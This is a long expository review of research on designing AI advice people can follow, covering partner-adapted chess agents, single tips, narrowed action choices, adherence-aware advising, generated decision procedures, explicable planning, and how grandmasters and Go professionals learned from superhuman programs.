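The agents in the main experiment had an exact copy of the partner they would play with. No adviser has an exact copy of a person, so Hamade and colleagues also tested the agents with partners they were not designed for.

Hamade and colleagues first changed the partner's skill, and found that overestimating it was safer than underestimating it in these games. Agents designed for the 1900-rated Maia still beat the Leela team in both games when they played with the 1100-rated one. Agents designed for the 1100-rated Maia were less reliable with the 1900-rated one. The attuned agent scored only 37.5% in the piece-naming game, and the tree agent scored 41.5% in the coin-flip game. The researchers suggest that an agent designed for weak players accepts worse moves in order to exploit their mistakes, and does worse when stronger players don't make them.

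The next tests used versions of Maia trained to imitate particular people. For two players, rated 1650 and 1950, a look-ahead agent with a model of each player scored 68% and 66.5%. When it had only the general 1900-rated Maia as a model, it scored 57% and 53%. A larger test used models of 23 players rated between 1400 and 1900, and gave the agent the general version of Maia nearest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%. It did significantly better than Leela with 18 of the 23 players, and the difference was not significant with the other five.

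Knowing a player's rating therefore helped, but the gain was about a fifth of the 16.5 points the agent won with a partner it knew exactly. Most of the benefit depended on details that a rating doesn't capture.

*Matilda* (2026), a paper on combining chess engines with models of human play, reports that adapting Maia to one person used to take at least 5,000 of that person's games. With about 1,000, the general version often predicted the person's moves better than the adapted one. A newer method, Maia4All, starts from the models of similar players and needs only about 20 games. If an adviser could use such a model as successfully as Hamade and colleagues' agents used theirs, it could fit its advice to an individual after a few evenings of play. Predicting a person's moves from 20 games does not show that an adviser could do this, because it would also need to estimate how the person would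 fare in unfamiliar positions.

Advice designed for the wrong kind of player can do more harm than advice that makes no allowance for the player. The clearest failure came with a partner that had the expected strength but a different style. Hamade and colleagues weakened Stockfish until it played about as well as the 1100-rated Maia. The look-ahead and attuned agents designed for Maia each scored 44% with this partner, worse than Leela, which made no allowance for its partner. A look-ahead agent designed for the weakened Stockfish scored 55% with it, so this partner could be helped.

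No people played in any of these games. Hamade and colleagues name experiments with human players as the natural next step.

### One recommendation in 500,000 positions

Narayanan and colleagues also studied a simpler kind of help, a single recommended move. The best recommendation is the move with the highest value for the player who will finish the game, as derived in the previous section. We call this the fitted move.

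They trained their own imitation model on 256 million positions from games by players rated between 400 and 2800. It takes the player's rating as an input, so the same model can imitate a beginner or a master. They then took 100,000 positions from human games at each of five ratings from 800 to 2400. In each position, they compared the person's actual move, Stockfish's move and the fitted move. After each of these moves, the model played the game to its end 64 times, moving for both sides at the player's rating.

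The fitted move gave the best results at every rating. Its lead over Stockfish's move fell from just over two points at 800 to about 0.3 at 2400, because stronger players make fewer of the mistakes that the fitted move allows for.

These leads are small partly because the positions were random, and in most positions it makes little difference which good move a player receives. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* shows how little help at random moments adds, although both players were versions of Stockfish weakened to a rating of 1500. One move from a top engine at a random moment left the average score at about 0.51, which is what White scores without help. Five such moves raised it only to 0.585, well below what one well-timed move achieved.

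The simulation also favours the fitted move, because the same model chose the move and then played out the game. Any error in its predictions of human play would have affected both steps and gone unnoticed. The 500,000 positions therefore show the size of the loss only if those predictions are accurate.

The same limit applies to the simulations of repeated advice in the previous section, though they do suggest where weak players need help. At a rating of 800, the adviser stepped in disproportionately often when the opponent's king was exposed, a pattern that was weaker or absent at higher ratings. Narayanan and colleagues propose that beginners can reach a winning attack but struggle to finish it, though they describe the analysis as preliminary. Hamade and colleagues found something similar in the coin-flip game, where the difference between the two Maia partners was greatest in nearly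 won positions, where a weak player has most to lose.

### Twenty players and 600 games

Narayanan and colleagues tested whether people behave as the model predicts by recruiting 20 players through local chess clubs. Seven had ratings between 800 and 1600, six between 1600 and 2000, and seven between 2000 and 2400. Each played 30 games, ten after a human move, ten after Stockfish's move and ten after the fitted move. Each side had three minutes per game, plus two seconds for each move. The opponent was the imitation model, set to the rating of the position.

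Below a rating of 2000, players did significantly better after the fitted move than after the other two. The fitted move led Stockfish's by more than 35 points at the lowest level, but there was no difference between them at the highest.

The 35 points were measured only in positions where the model predicted that the fitted move would beat both Stockfish's move and the model's usual play by at least 20 points. The researchers chose 100 such positions because, with random ones, they would have needed tens of thousands of games to detect differences as small as those in the simulation. The study shows that such positions exist and that the model can find them for weaker players. It doesn't show how often they come up, but the average of two points in the simulation suggests that they are rare.

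The exact size of the lead is also uncertain. The lowest of the three rating groups had seven players at ten games each, or about 70 games for each kind of move. That is enough to detect a 35-point gap but not to distinguish it reliably from a 25-point one.

The model predicted a gap of at least 20 points at every skill level, but the actual gap was much larger for the weakest players, and there was none for the strongest. The model seems to have overestimated how well weak players would cope after Stockfish's move and underestimated how well strong players would. Choosing positions with large predicted gaps may have added to the error for the strongest players, because it favors positions where the model overestimates the gap. An adviser that relied on this model would make unnecessary allowances for experts.

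Players also had no chance to refuse the advice. Each game began from the position after the recommended move, because the experiment was meant to test which move leads to the best result when a player accepts it. This removes the problem of partial adherence. A real player might reject Stockfish's move because it looks strange, and so avoid the harm it would have done, but might also reject a fitted move that looks too modest. The experiment doesn't show which would happen more often.

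The fitted move is the best one against an opponent of the player's own strength, who also makes mistakes, so part of its lead may come from positions that are hard for that opponent. That part would shrink against a much stronger opponent.

### People with Maia as a partner

Human players have also tried the piece-naming game with an AI. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) paired 21 members of a chess club with Maia, set to a rating of 1500. The players' ratings ranged from 400 to 2200. On each turn, the player chose whether to name a piece for Maia to move or to move a piece that Maia named. Each pair played against a program rated close to the human player.

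The teams won 13 games, drew four and lost four. This is a good record, but it doesn't show how much Maia contributed, because the players did not also face the same opponents alone or with a stronger engine as partner. Maia also predicts what a 1500-rated person would do regardless of who its partner is, whereas the look-ahead agent tries to choose pieces that suit a particular partner.

On scales from 0 to 6, the players gave their partner, Maia, an average of 3.0 for trust and 2.7 for satisfaction. The researchers had not told them how strong it was, and several assumed at first that it was better than they were. One player lost confidence in it because a single early move gave away a knight. Another called its moves "either reasonable or really, really stupid" and concluded that it could play well but sometimes chose not to. Some players named the piece themselves whenever a mistake would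 be serious, to limit what Maia could do wrong.

Nargund and colleagues chose Maia because they expected its human-like mistakes to make it easier to understand, but those mistakes gave some players a reason to stop relying on it. People may react the same way to a partner that deliberately plays below its strength to suit them, because they see the weaker move but not the reason for it. Games between programs can't measure this reaction, but larger tests with people would be practical because visitors to the Maia team's website, Maia Chess, can already play hand and brain with Maia.

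## How can advice be designed so that a person can follow it?

A designer can make advice easier to follow by reducing it to one short rule, removing the bad options, speaking only at critical moments, writing out a procedure, or choosing a plan that people already expect. In large experiments, the single rule and the removal of options each improved people's results. Every design loses some of what a person would gain by following the optimal advice perfectly. But most of them need far less knowledge of the person than the chess programs in the previous section, which worked best with an exact copy of their partner.

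### One tip, chosen for its effect

Some good strategies are easy to state but hard to discover. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) gives the example of doctors who have learned to avoid delays by ordering laboratory tests early in a patient's visit. A new doctor may not notice the benefit, because many other things affect how long a visit takes.

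Bastani and colleagues built an algorithm that finds one such rule and offers it as a tip. A tip has the form "if the situation is of this kind, take this action". In every other situation the person carries on as before. The algorithm chooses the tip in four steps:

1. It works out Q(s, a, π*), the result of each action if perfect play follows.
2. It takes records of people doing the task without advice.
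3. For each candidate tip, it replaces the recorded action with the tip's action wherever the tip applies, and adds up the Q scores.
4. It selects the tip with the highest total.

A tip scores well if people often fail to do what it recommends and do much worse as a result. But the score covers only situations that people reached without the tip. If a tip led people into new situations that they handled badly, as the brilliant move did to Hart's player, the score would not reflect it. Bastani and colleagues report that this was not a serious problem in practice, because the situations people reached did not change much.

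They tested the tips in a computer game about a restaurant kitchen. The player tells a chef, a sous-chef and a server when to chop, cook and plate, and tries to finish four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Each worker is slow at some jobs, so leaving a worker idle can be better than assigning them a job they do slowly.

In the main phase, 1,317 people played the easier version, which had three rounds with all three workers. The harder version had 1,011 players, who lost their chef after two rounds and had to manage four more without one. Each participant received no tip, the algorithm's tip, the tip experienced players recommended most often, or a tip from a simpler algorithm that looked for frequent differences between human and optimal play.

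In the easier version, the algorithm's tip was that the chef should never plate. By the last round, 35% of the people who received it played optimally, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. In the harder version, the tip was that the server should cook twice, and 19% of the people who received it reached optimal play, compared with under 1% in every other group. People without a tip needed four rounds to do as well as people with the tip did in their first. Most people with the tip still fell short of the optimum, because one rule cannot convey a whole strategy.

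The simpler algorithm's tip for the harder version of the game was to have the sous-chef plate twice. The optimal strategy includes this, but people who received the tip did worse than people who received none. Bastani and colleagues suggest that the tip drew attention to the end of the game, when it was too late to save much time, and away from cooking, which was the bottleneck.

Experienced players wrongly recommended that the server cook once, and people followed this tip more often than the algorithm's correct one. The server cooks slowly, and players had just spent two rounds learning to keep the server from cooking. Adherence to the correct tip more than doubled over the four rounds. One player ignored it at first because it seemed counter-intuitive, but tried it after running into trouble and did better.

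Bastani and colleagues conclude that when the best strategy is counter-intuitive, people follow better tips less readily. In their trial, the better tip still led to better results, even though people followed it less. Adherence also overstates the effect of an intuitive tip, because people told to have the server cook once did so about as often as people who received no tip.

A tip helps only those who would otherwise have acted differently. Suppose a natural tip recommends an action that saves one time step, and raises the share of people who take it from 70% to 80%. The tip saves an average of 0.1 steps per person. A counter-intuitive tip recommending an action that saves five steps, which nobody took before, saves an average of 1.5 steps per person even if it persuades only 30% of people.

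The trial suited counter-intuitive advice because players could test the tip over four similar rounds and see the result each time. A patient choosing an operation has no practice rounds, so adherence on the first attempt matters much more. The algorithm does not account for adherence, because it is hard to predict before anyone has seen the tip. It looks for the tip that would work best if people adopted it.

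### Fewer options, with the choice left to the person

Because people can ignore tips, a system can instead remove the options an AI rates as poor and ask the person to choose from the rest. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested such a system in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*.

The AI scores every available action, and the system rescales the scores so that the best action has 1 and the worst has 0. The system then offers the person the best action and any other whose score is within a margin ε of it. Suppose the rescaled scores are 1, 0.95, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The person chooses between two actions if ε = 0.1, among three if ε = 0.25, and among all five if ε = 1. If ε = 0, the person is offered only the best action, and so in effect delegates the decision to the AI.

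The designer finds the best ε by trying different values with real users. Giving a small random boost to the score of every action except the best makes average results change smoothly with ε. A search can then discard ranges of ε that do badly and test more values in the promising ones. Because the values of ε range from the AI acting alone to the person acting alone, the best value cannot do worse on average than either.

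Straitouri and colleagues tested the system in a game about a forest fire. The map has 100 tiles. On each turn the player puts out one burning tile, and fire may spread from the others. The score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end. The system faded out the burning tiles that the player was not allowed to choose. In all, 1,600 people played 16,000 games with various values of ε.

People did best with ε near 0.1, where their average reward was 29.65% higher than when they played unaided and 2.31% higher than the AI's own. The AI alone played much better than unaided people, so most of the improvement came from the AI, which had already narrowed the choice to actions it rated nearly equal. The experiment doesn't show what people noticed that the AI missed.

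If the AI's first choice were always right, the best ε would be 0 and the person would add nothing. Leaving the person a choice therefore helps only if the AI has flaws or lacks information. But narrowing the options also stops people from correcting a large error. The Alibaba warehouse workers who found that an order fitted a smaller box could not have used that box if the system had ruled it out.

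The design also needs the system to be present at every step. The system's scores do not account for the person's later mistakes, which it handles by narrowing the later choices too. Someone who lost the system halfway through would have the same problem as a chess player whose engine stops advising after two moves.

Straitouri and colleagues note that they tested only one simple game and used the same ε in every situation. They demonstrated their search for the best ε with 30,000 simulated plays based on the study's data. A game company could collect that many plays, but a hospital could not experiment on patients in the same way.

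### Advice only at critical moments

Constant help can be irritating, and much of it may be unnecessary. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) models an adviser that can either recommend an action or defer, leaving the person to act from habit. It extends Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model by letting adherence vary with the situation and the recommendation. The designer also sets a penalty β for each piece of advice, to represent the burden of being interrupted.

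The penalty acts as a threshold. Chen and colleagues prove that the best adviser speaks only when advising now, and then advising as well as possible afterwards, would bring at least β more than staying silent for the rest of the task.

Suppose that the last decision in a task has one good action, worth 0.4 more than any other, and that β is 0.1. The adviser's choice depends on how far advice changes the chance that the person takes this action:

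| Person | Chance of the good action without advice | Chance with advice | Gain from speaking | Adviser's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who usually accepts advice | 20% | 90% | 0.28 | Speak |
| Novice who usually rejects it | 20% | 30% | 0.04 | Defer |
| Expert | 85% | 95% | 0.04 | Defer |

Advice can do harm in this model, because a person who rejects a recommendation always takes some other action. If someone would take the good action 70% of the time unprompted but accepts it only 60% of the time as advice, recommending it lowers the chance that they take it from 70% to 60%.

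Deferring gives up every gain smaller than β, and these can add up over a long task. The adviser also needs to know the person's habits and how they respond to advice in each situation. Chen and colleagues give algorithms that learn this from experience. One starts with estimates that people will accept all advice, plans on that basis, and lowers the estimates as people refuse. When the adviser knows nothing about the task or the person, the number of practice runs in their guarantee grows with the fifth power of the task's length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by 32.

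A small trial suggests that people are more likely to follow advice when they receive it less often. *Algorithmic Advice* (Sinchaisri, 2026), a talk by one of the designers of the kitchen tips, describes a game in which 60 students chose where to park a food truck. Students who received advice 10% of the time followed it in 98.5% of cases, compared with 84.7% for students who received it 90% of the time. The students advised less often also earned more after the advice stopped, 14.1 against 11.1.

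The trial compared amounts of advice, so it does not show the value of giving advice at the right moments. The earlier comparison of well-timed and random engine moves in chess is better evidence about timing.

### Short written procedures

A written procedure tells a person how to reach a decision, and the person can keep using it without the AI. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues, 2022) introduces a way to generate such procedures automatically.

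They count a strategy as best if it gives the highest value after subtracting the cost of the time and thought it requires. This already rules out strategies that are excellent but exhausting. The method has five steps:

1. The designers describe the decision as a set of facts that the person can look up at a cost.
2. A learning algorithm finds the best strategy for what to look up and when to stop.
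3. A second program approximates that strategy with a logical formula.
4. A third program turns the formula into an ordered list of steps and drops conditions that are not needed.
5. A dictionary written by the designers puts the steps into everyday language.

One test task is to plan a cheap road trip that ends in a city with an airport. Looking up a hotel price costs $10. Hotels along the way cost between $30 and $45, so a lookup there can save at most $15. Airport hotels cost between $260 and $380, except for one that costs $20. The generated strategy is to look up the most distant hotels first and stop once the cheapest possible price appears. Without advice, people tend to plan less far ahead.

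The first experiment compared a written procedure with a flowchart, the format used in *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020). People using the flowchart had to think of a possible lookup and then check whether the strategy allowed it, while those using the procedure could read what to look up. The researchers wrote the procedure by hand for this experiment.

The 42 participants saw only coloured circles and instructions for clicking on them. They did not know that the numbers behind the circles were rewards, so they could follow the strategy but not understand its purpose. With the procedure, 85.2% of clicks agreed with the strategy, compared with 68.8% with the flowchart, and each round took 21.0 seconds instead of 31.6. The clicks made with the procedure would have earned a slightly higher score, but the difference was not statistically significant.

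In the second experiment, 109 people planned road trips and chose mortgages, either with an automatically generated procedure or without help. Those given the procedure were free to ignore it. Becker and colleagues report that it significantly improved performance on both tasks.

The researchers call their procedures "lossy simplifications" of the computed strategies, and acknowledge that some optimal strategies may be too complex to approximate well in words. The road trip has a simple strategy because the most important prices are all at the end of the journey, but a chess position may have no such pattern.

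### Plans that match what people expect

An excellent plan can look like a mistake to someone with different information. In explicable planning, a robot chooses a worse plan because it is closer to what the person watching expects. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) combines this with the alternative of following the better plan and giving the person the information they lack.

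Their method needs two descriptions of the task, the robot's own and the one the person believes the robot is using. It looks for a plan and a set of corrections to the person's beliefs such that the plan is the best one available according to the corrected beliefs. Among these combinations it chooses the one with the lowest total:

total = number of corrections + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the optimal plan)

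The designer sets α, the weight of each unit of extra plan cost relative to each correction. In an invented example, a robot has to reach a room in a damaged building, and its supervisor wrongly believes that two doors are locked. The supervisor expects the robot to go round the outside, at a cost of 14. A route through one of the doors costs 11, and the optimal route, through both, costs 10.

| Route | Cost | Corrections needed | Total at α = 0.2 | Total at α = 0.5 | Total at α = 2 |
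|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round the outside | 14 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Through one door | 11 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Through both doors | 10 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At α = 0.2 the robot takes the route the person expects, which is four units worse than the optimal route. At α = 0.5 it corrects one of the person's beliefs and takes a route one unit worse than the optimal one. At α = 2 it takes the optimal route and explains both doors. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a robot in a collapsed building, or a rover on Mars, may have so little bandwidth that the expected plan is the better choice.

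Actions can also replace some of the corrections. In one plan from a robot example in *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019), the robot opens a door, so it doesn't need to explain the door's status. It still has to explain that another path is blocked.

This research is only indirectly about advice. In Chakraborti and colleagues' formal model, the person watches the robot and doesn't carry out any later steps. An expected plan may be easier to accept, but it isn't necessarily easier to execute well. The tip "the server should cook once" matched players' expectations fairly closely, but following it ruled out optimal play.

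### Agreeing with people and correcting them

An adviser that often contradicts people may lose their trust, and they may then ignore its advice when they need it most. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, argue that this creates a conflict between agreeing with people where they feel confident, which they call alignment, and being right where people are unsure and often wrong, which they call complementarity.

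In this model, a person who feels confident always follows their own judgement. A person who is unsure follows the AI with probability r, which is 1 minus the share of confident cases in which the AI disagrees with them. If the AI disagrees in 40% of those cases, the person follows it 60% of the time when unsure.

Suppose that a person is right half the time when unsure. These invented figures compare four advisers:

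| Adviser | Disagreement where the person is confident | AI's accuracy where the person is unsure | Person's final accuracy where unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to correct | 40% | 90% | 74% |
| Compromise | 20% | 85% | 78% |
| Trained to agree | 0% | 65% | 65% |
| Separate models for each aim | 0% | 90% | 90% |

The compromise does better than either extreme but worse than separate models. Amin and colleagues prove that as a single model approaches the best possible agreement, the accuracy it loses where people are unsure, for each further unit of agreement, grows without limit. The proof uses a standard, fairly simple type of model and assumes that the two aims keep requiring opposite changes to its settings.

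Their remedy is to train one model for each aim and show the person advice from whichever model is more confident. This choice depends only on the case, so a flexible enough single model could in principle learn to give the same advice. The theorem therefore applies to models that have to compromise between the two aims, not to every possible single model.

Amin and colleagues tested the approach on images of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. People alone were right 65.1% of the time.

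| Adviser | AI alone | Person with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to correct | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, choosing the more confident | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The two models together gave the best team result, and the model trained to agree left people worse off than having no AI. But the researchers simulated the human decisions, using answers and confidence estimates from a pilot study. The results show what would happen if trust worked as the researchers assumed, but they don't test that assumption.

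The last row also shows that a person who always accepted the advice would have done more than seven points better than the team. The model excludes this possibility because it is built on the assumption that confident people never listen. Under that assumption, advice can't correct their confident mistakes, although a superhuman adviser might be most useful there. The kitchen trial gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Its players had good reason to think that the server should not cook, but more of them followed the advice to let it cook as they saw that work.

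### Choosing among the designs

The choice depends largely on how often the adviser can help and how well the designer can predict what people will do.

| Design | When the AI has to be available | What the designer needs to know about people |
|---|---|---|
| Single tip | Before the task | Records of what people do without advice |
| Written procedure | Before the task | How costly each step is for them |
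| Narrowed choices | At every step | Nothing in advance, but many trials to set ε |
| Selective advice | Throughout, though it seldom speaks | Their habits, and when they accept advice |
| Expected plan | When making the plan | What they believe about the task |
| Separate models for agreeing and correcting | At every decision | Where they feel confident |

If the adviser can help only before the task begins, a tip is useful when many people make the same serious mistake. A company with good records of its employees' decisions could find such a mistake without modelling any individual. A written procedure is useful when the whole strategy is simple enough to write down.

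If the adviser can be present throughout, narrowing the options is safer when people are hard to predict, because it doesn't depend on a forecast of what they will do. Selective advice is less intrusive, but if the forecast is poor, the adviser will speak at the wrong moments or stay silent when advice is needed. The chess experiments showed that help tailored to the wrong kind of partner can be worse than untailored help.

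The designer also has to consider what happens when the help ends. Sinchaisri describes two experiments in which 102 and 400 people decided how much to charge an electric car on a journey with uncertain traffic. Some received precise advice, such as a percentage to charge, while others received broad advice, such as to charge just enough for the next two stretches of road.

People did better with precise advice while they were receiving it. After the advice stopped, 76% of those who had received broad advice in the first experiment kept to the optimal strategy, compared with 55% of those who had received precise advice. In the second experiment, broad advice again led to better results afterwards on a similar route with different traffic, but not on a completely different route. The advantage also disappeared when the precise advice came with a reason. Designers should therefore prefer precise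 instructions if they expect the adviser to remain available, and a principle people can apply themselves if they expect people to continue alone on similar tasks.

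## Can explanation or teaching replace simpler advice?

Teaching and explanation can replace some simpler advice, but not all of it. Strong players learn from superhuman programs, mostly by studying many of the programs' moves and exploring the alternatives. This takes time, and the players still don't reach the programs' level. A short explanation of one recommendation takes less time, but it can't convey a reason that consists of hundreds of variations. Such an explanation also reliably improves decisions only if it helps the person tell good advice from bad.

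The designs in the previous section mostly treat the person's ability as fixed. If an adviser could raise that ability, it could keep recommending the best action while the person learned to follow it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human games seem to lack, and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

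AlphaZero keeps no list of its ideas. When it evaluates a position, its neural network produces a long series of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that a position contains more of the concept the further its activations lie in that direction. They searched for such directions in three steps:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. The ideas that matter in such positions are probably ones the program learned late in its training.
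2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with weaker lines that the search had also considered.
3. They looked for a direction that used as few of the numbers as possible and on which the preferred line scored higher than the weaker lines at every step. If the purpose of a plan was to avoid something, they looked for a direction on which it scored lower.

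Two filters then removed most of the candidates. The first kept a concept only if a weaker program could learn it. This student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program less than a fifth of the time. The researchers trained it on examples of the concept and checked whether it improved on new ones. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept a concept only if positions from AlphaZero's games could account for it better than positions from human games could, and it removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

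Because of the filters, the grandmasters studied only concepts that another learner had already picked up. But the figures don't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable, since many of the discarded directions may not have corresponded to any real idea.

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

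| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. They still missed more than half of the puzzles after the lesson, so an adviser that assumed the lesson had worked and left them to find the next such move alone would usually have been wrong.

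The study had no control group, so it can't show that the lesson caused the improvement. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, since each player saw only four per concept before the lesson and about four after. The players may also have become more willing to look for strange moves in general, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The player with the lowest first score gained the most and the one with the highest gained the least, which tends to happen whenever first scores depend partly on luck.

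A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped separate these effects. The researchers made that comparison with the student program but not with people. The program learned much less from random positions than from examples of the concept.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appears. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, those results imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain could still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

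Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which is fair. The result makes it plausible that the best human players can learn some unfamiliar ideas from examples alone. It doesn't show that they would remember those ideas a month later or win more games with them, or that ordinary players could learn them.

### What Go professionals learned

The game of Go is a much larger test, because superhuman programs arrived suddenly and records of professional games go back centuries. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, a paper on how people and algorithms learn from each other, reports that AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move.

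Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, graded more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, covering only the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–2017.

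*Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes similar findings by Choi and colleagues. In their data, the quality of individual decisions rose by more than half a percentage point within a year of a free engine's release in early 2017, and levelled off about two points above where it started in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

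Watching a superhuman program play seems to have taught Go professionals little. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) evaluates 1.3 million moves played by 357 Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. After AlphaGo's victory, players could study its moves but not its calculations. From October 2017, open-source programs such as Leela Zero showed them the estimated chance of winning after each possible move and how the program would respond. The professionals' play clearly improved only after these programs became available.

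Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn more from an AI's reasoning than from its actions alone. The timing fits that conclusion, but the open-source programs also let players ask about any position as often as they liked, including positions from their own games. The comparison can't separate the benefit of seeing the AI's reasoning from the benefit of unlimited practice with a strong tutor. Some of the improvement may also have been a delayed response to AlphaGo's games.

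*Computers and chess masters* describes another study with better evidence that access to the programs helped players improve. Go players in the Korean army, who could not use the open-source program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Army service may also have left the soldiers less time to practise, so the programs may not account for the whole difference.

### Whether the players understood or copied

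A professional could improve by memorising a program's moves without learning anything that applies elsewhere. Shin and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in several ways:

- About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice. The researchers removed these, and the remaining moves still showed the improvement.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence of moves that had never occurred before in the records. Players could hardly have memorised answers for such positions, but their moves between 21 and 50 also improved.
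- Players responded better after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred sequence, when a memorised sequence would no longer have helped.

Players also began to leave known sequences earlier, and their new moves improved more than their other moves. Before the programs arrived, the first new move in a game was about 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for differences between players and stages of the game. Afterwards, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09. Players therefore lost much less move quality by experimenting, although new moves were still no better than other moves on average.

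These tests make pure memorisation an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that players understood the reasons behind the programs' moves. A player who has seen a program avoid a certain formation of stones in hundreds of positions may learn to avoid it too, without being able to say why it is bad. The player then chooses better moves, even in new positions, but may never have understood the advice behind them. Some of the moves that differed from KataGo's first choice could also have come from another program, or from KataGo's second choice.

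Go players may have had less to learn than AlphaGo's victory suggested. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace then returned to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared. Programs that had learned without human games arrived at many of the same openings as people. Beheim measured mainly the first few moves, so players may still have made better decisions later in the game.

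Go is a favourable case for teaching because the teacher and the pupils agreed about a great deal, the pupils were professionals, and they could test each lesson in their next game. An AI whose best actions were further from existing practice would have more to teach, and its pupils might take longer to learn it.

### Why a correct explanation may be too long

One of Schut and colleagues' puzzles shows how little a short explanation may convey. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it further, provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This weakened the opponent's king, so four moves later White could give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost.

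"The move provokes a weakness" is a correct explanation, and any grandmaster knows the idea. But a player can't learn from it that the weakness will justify giving up the queen, or when to give it up. Schut and colleagues warn that even their longer descriptions of AlphaZero's concepts may be incomplete.

The difficulty grows with the number of replies the opponent has. Suppose a plan requires five more moves from the player, the opponent has three serious replies before each move, and each reply needs a different answer. A complete explanation must then contain 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 answers. Suppose also that the opponent chooses the most likely reply 70% of the time, the second most likely 20% and the third 10%.

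| Replies explained at each turn | Answers in the explanation | Chance that the explanation covers the whole game |
|---|---|---|
| The likeliest one | 5 | 17% |
| The two likeliest | 62 | 59% |
| All three | 363 | 100% |

With one more turn, the complete explanation would contain 1,092 answers. An explanation of a single line of play is easy to read, but in this example the opponent will leave that line in five games out of six.

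A rule can sometimes replace the list. If the right answer to every reply is to keep the king in front of a pawn, one sentence covers all 363 cases. The written procedures in the previous section work because the road-trip task has such a pattern. But Hamade and colleagues argue that a chess move may be good only because many unrelated variations happen to turn out well. In that case no rule generates the answers, and no wording will make the explanation much shorter.

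When a move has too many variations to explain within a fixed length, an adviser can leave most of them out, but then the player can't tell whether the missing ones matter. Or it can recommend a different move that it can explain in full. That move may be weaker, so the adviser still has to choose between the best advice and simpler advice.

The Go programs avoided the limit because players could test the moves they had questions about. A player who wonders why an obvious reply fails can try it and see how the program responds, without reading the other 362 answers. The explanation can then focus on the variations this player would have got wrong. This works better for study between games than for a decision somebody has to make in the next minute.

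### When explanations improve a single decision

An explanation can make people agree with an AI more often without making them right more often. Suppose an AI gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. Anyone who rejects a right recommendation makes a mistake, and anyone who rejects a wrong one avoids a mistake. These invented figures compare three forms of advice:

| Form of advice | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
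|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 68 | 72 |
| Persuasive explanation | 65 of 80 | 13 of 20 | 78 | 72 |
| Explanation the person can check | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 | 92 |

The persuasive explanation gets the person to accept the AI's recommendation in ten more cases, but the AI is wrong in half of them, so the number of correct decisions doesn't change. The checkable explanation leads to almost the same level of agreement but 20 more correct decisions, because the person accepts more of the right recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones. A researcher who measured only agreement would see little difference between the two explanations.

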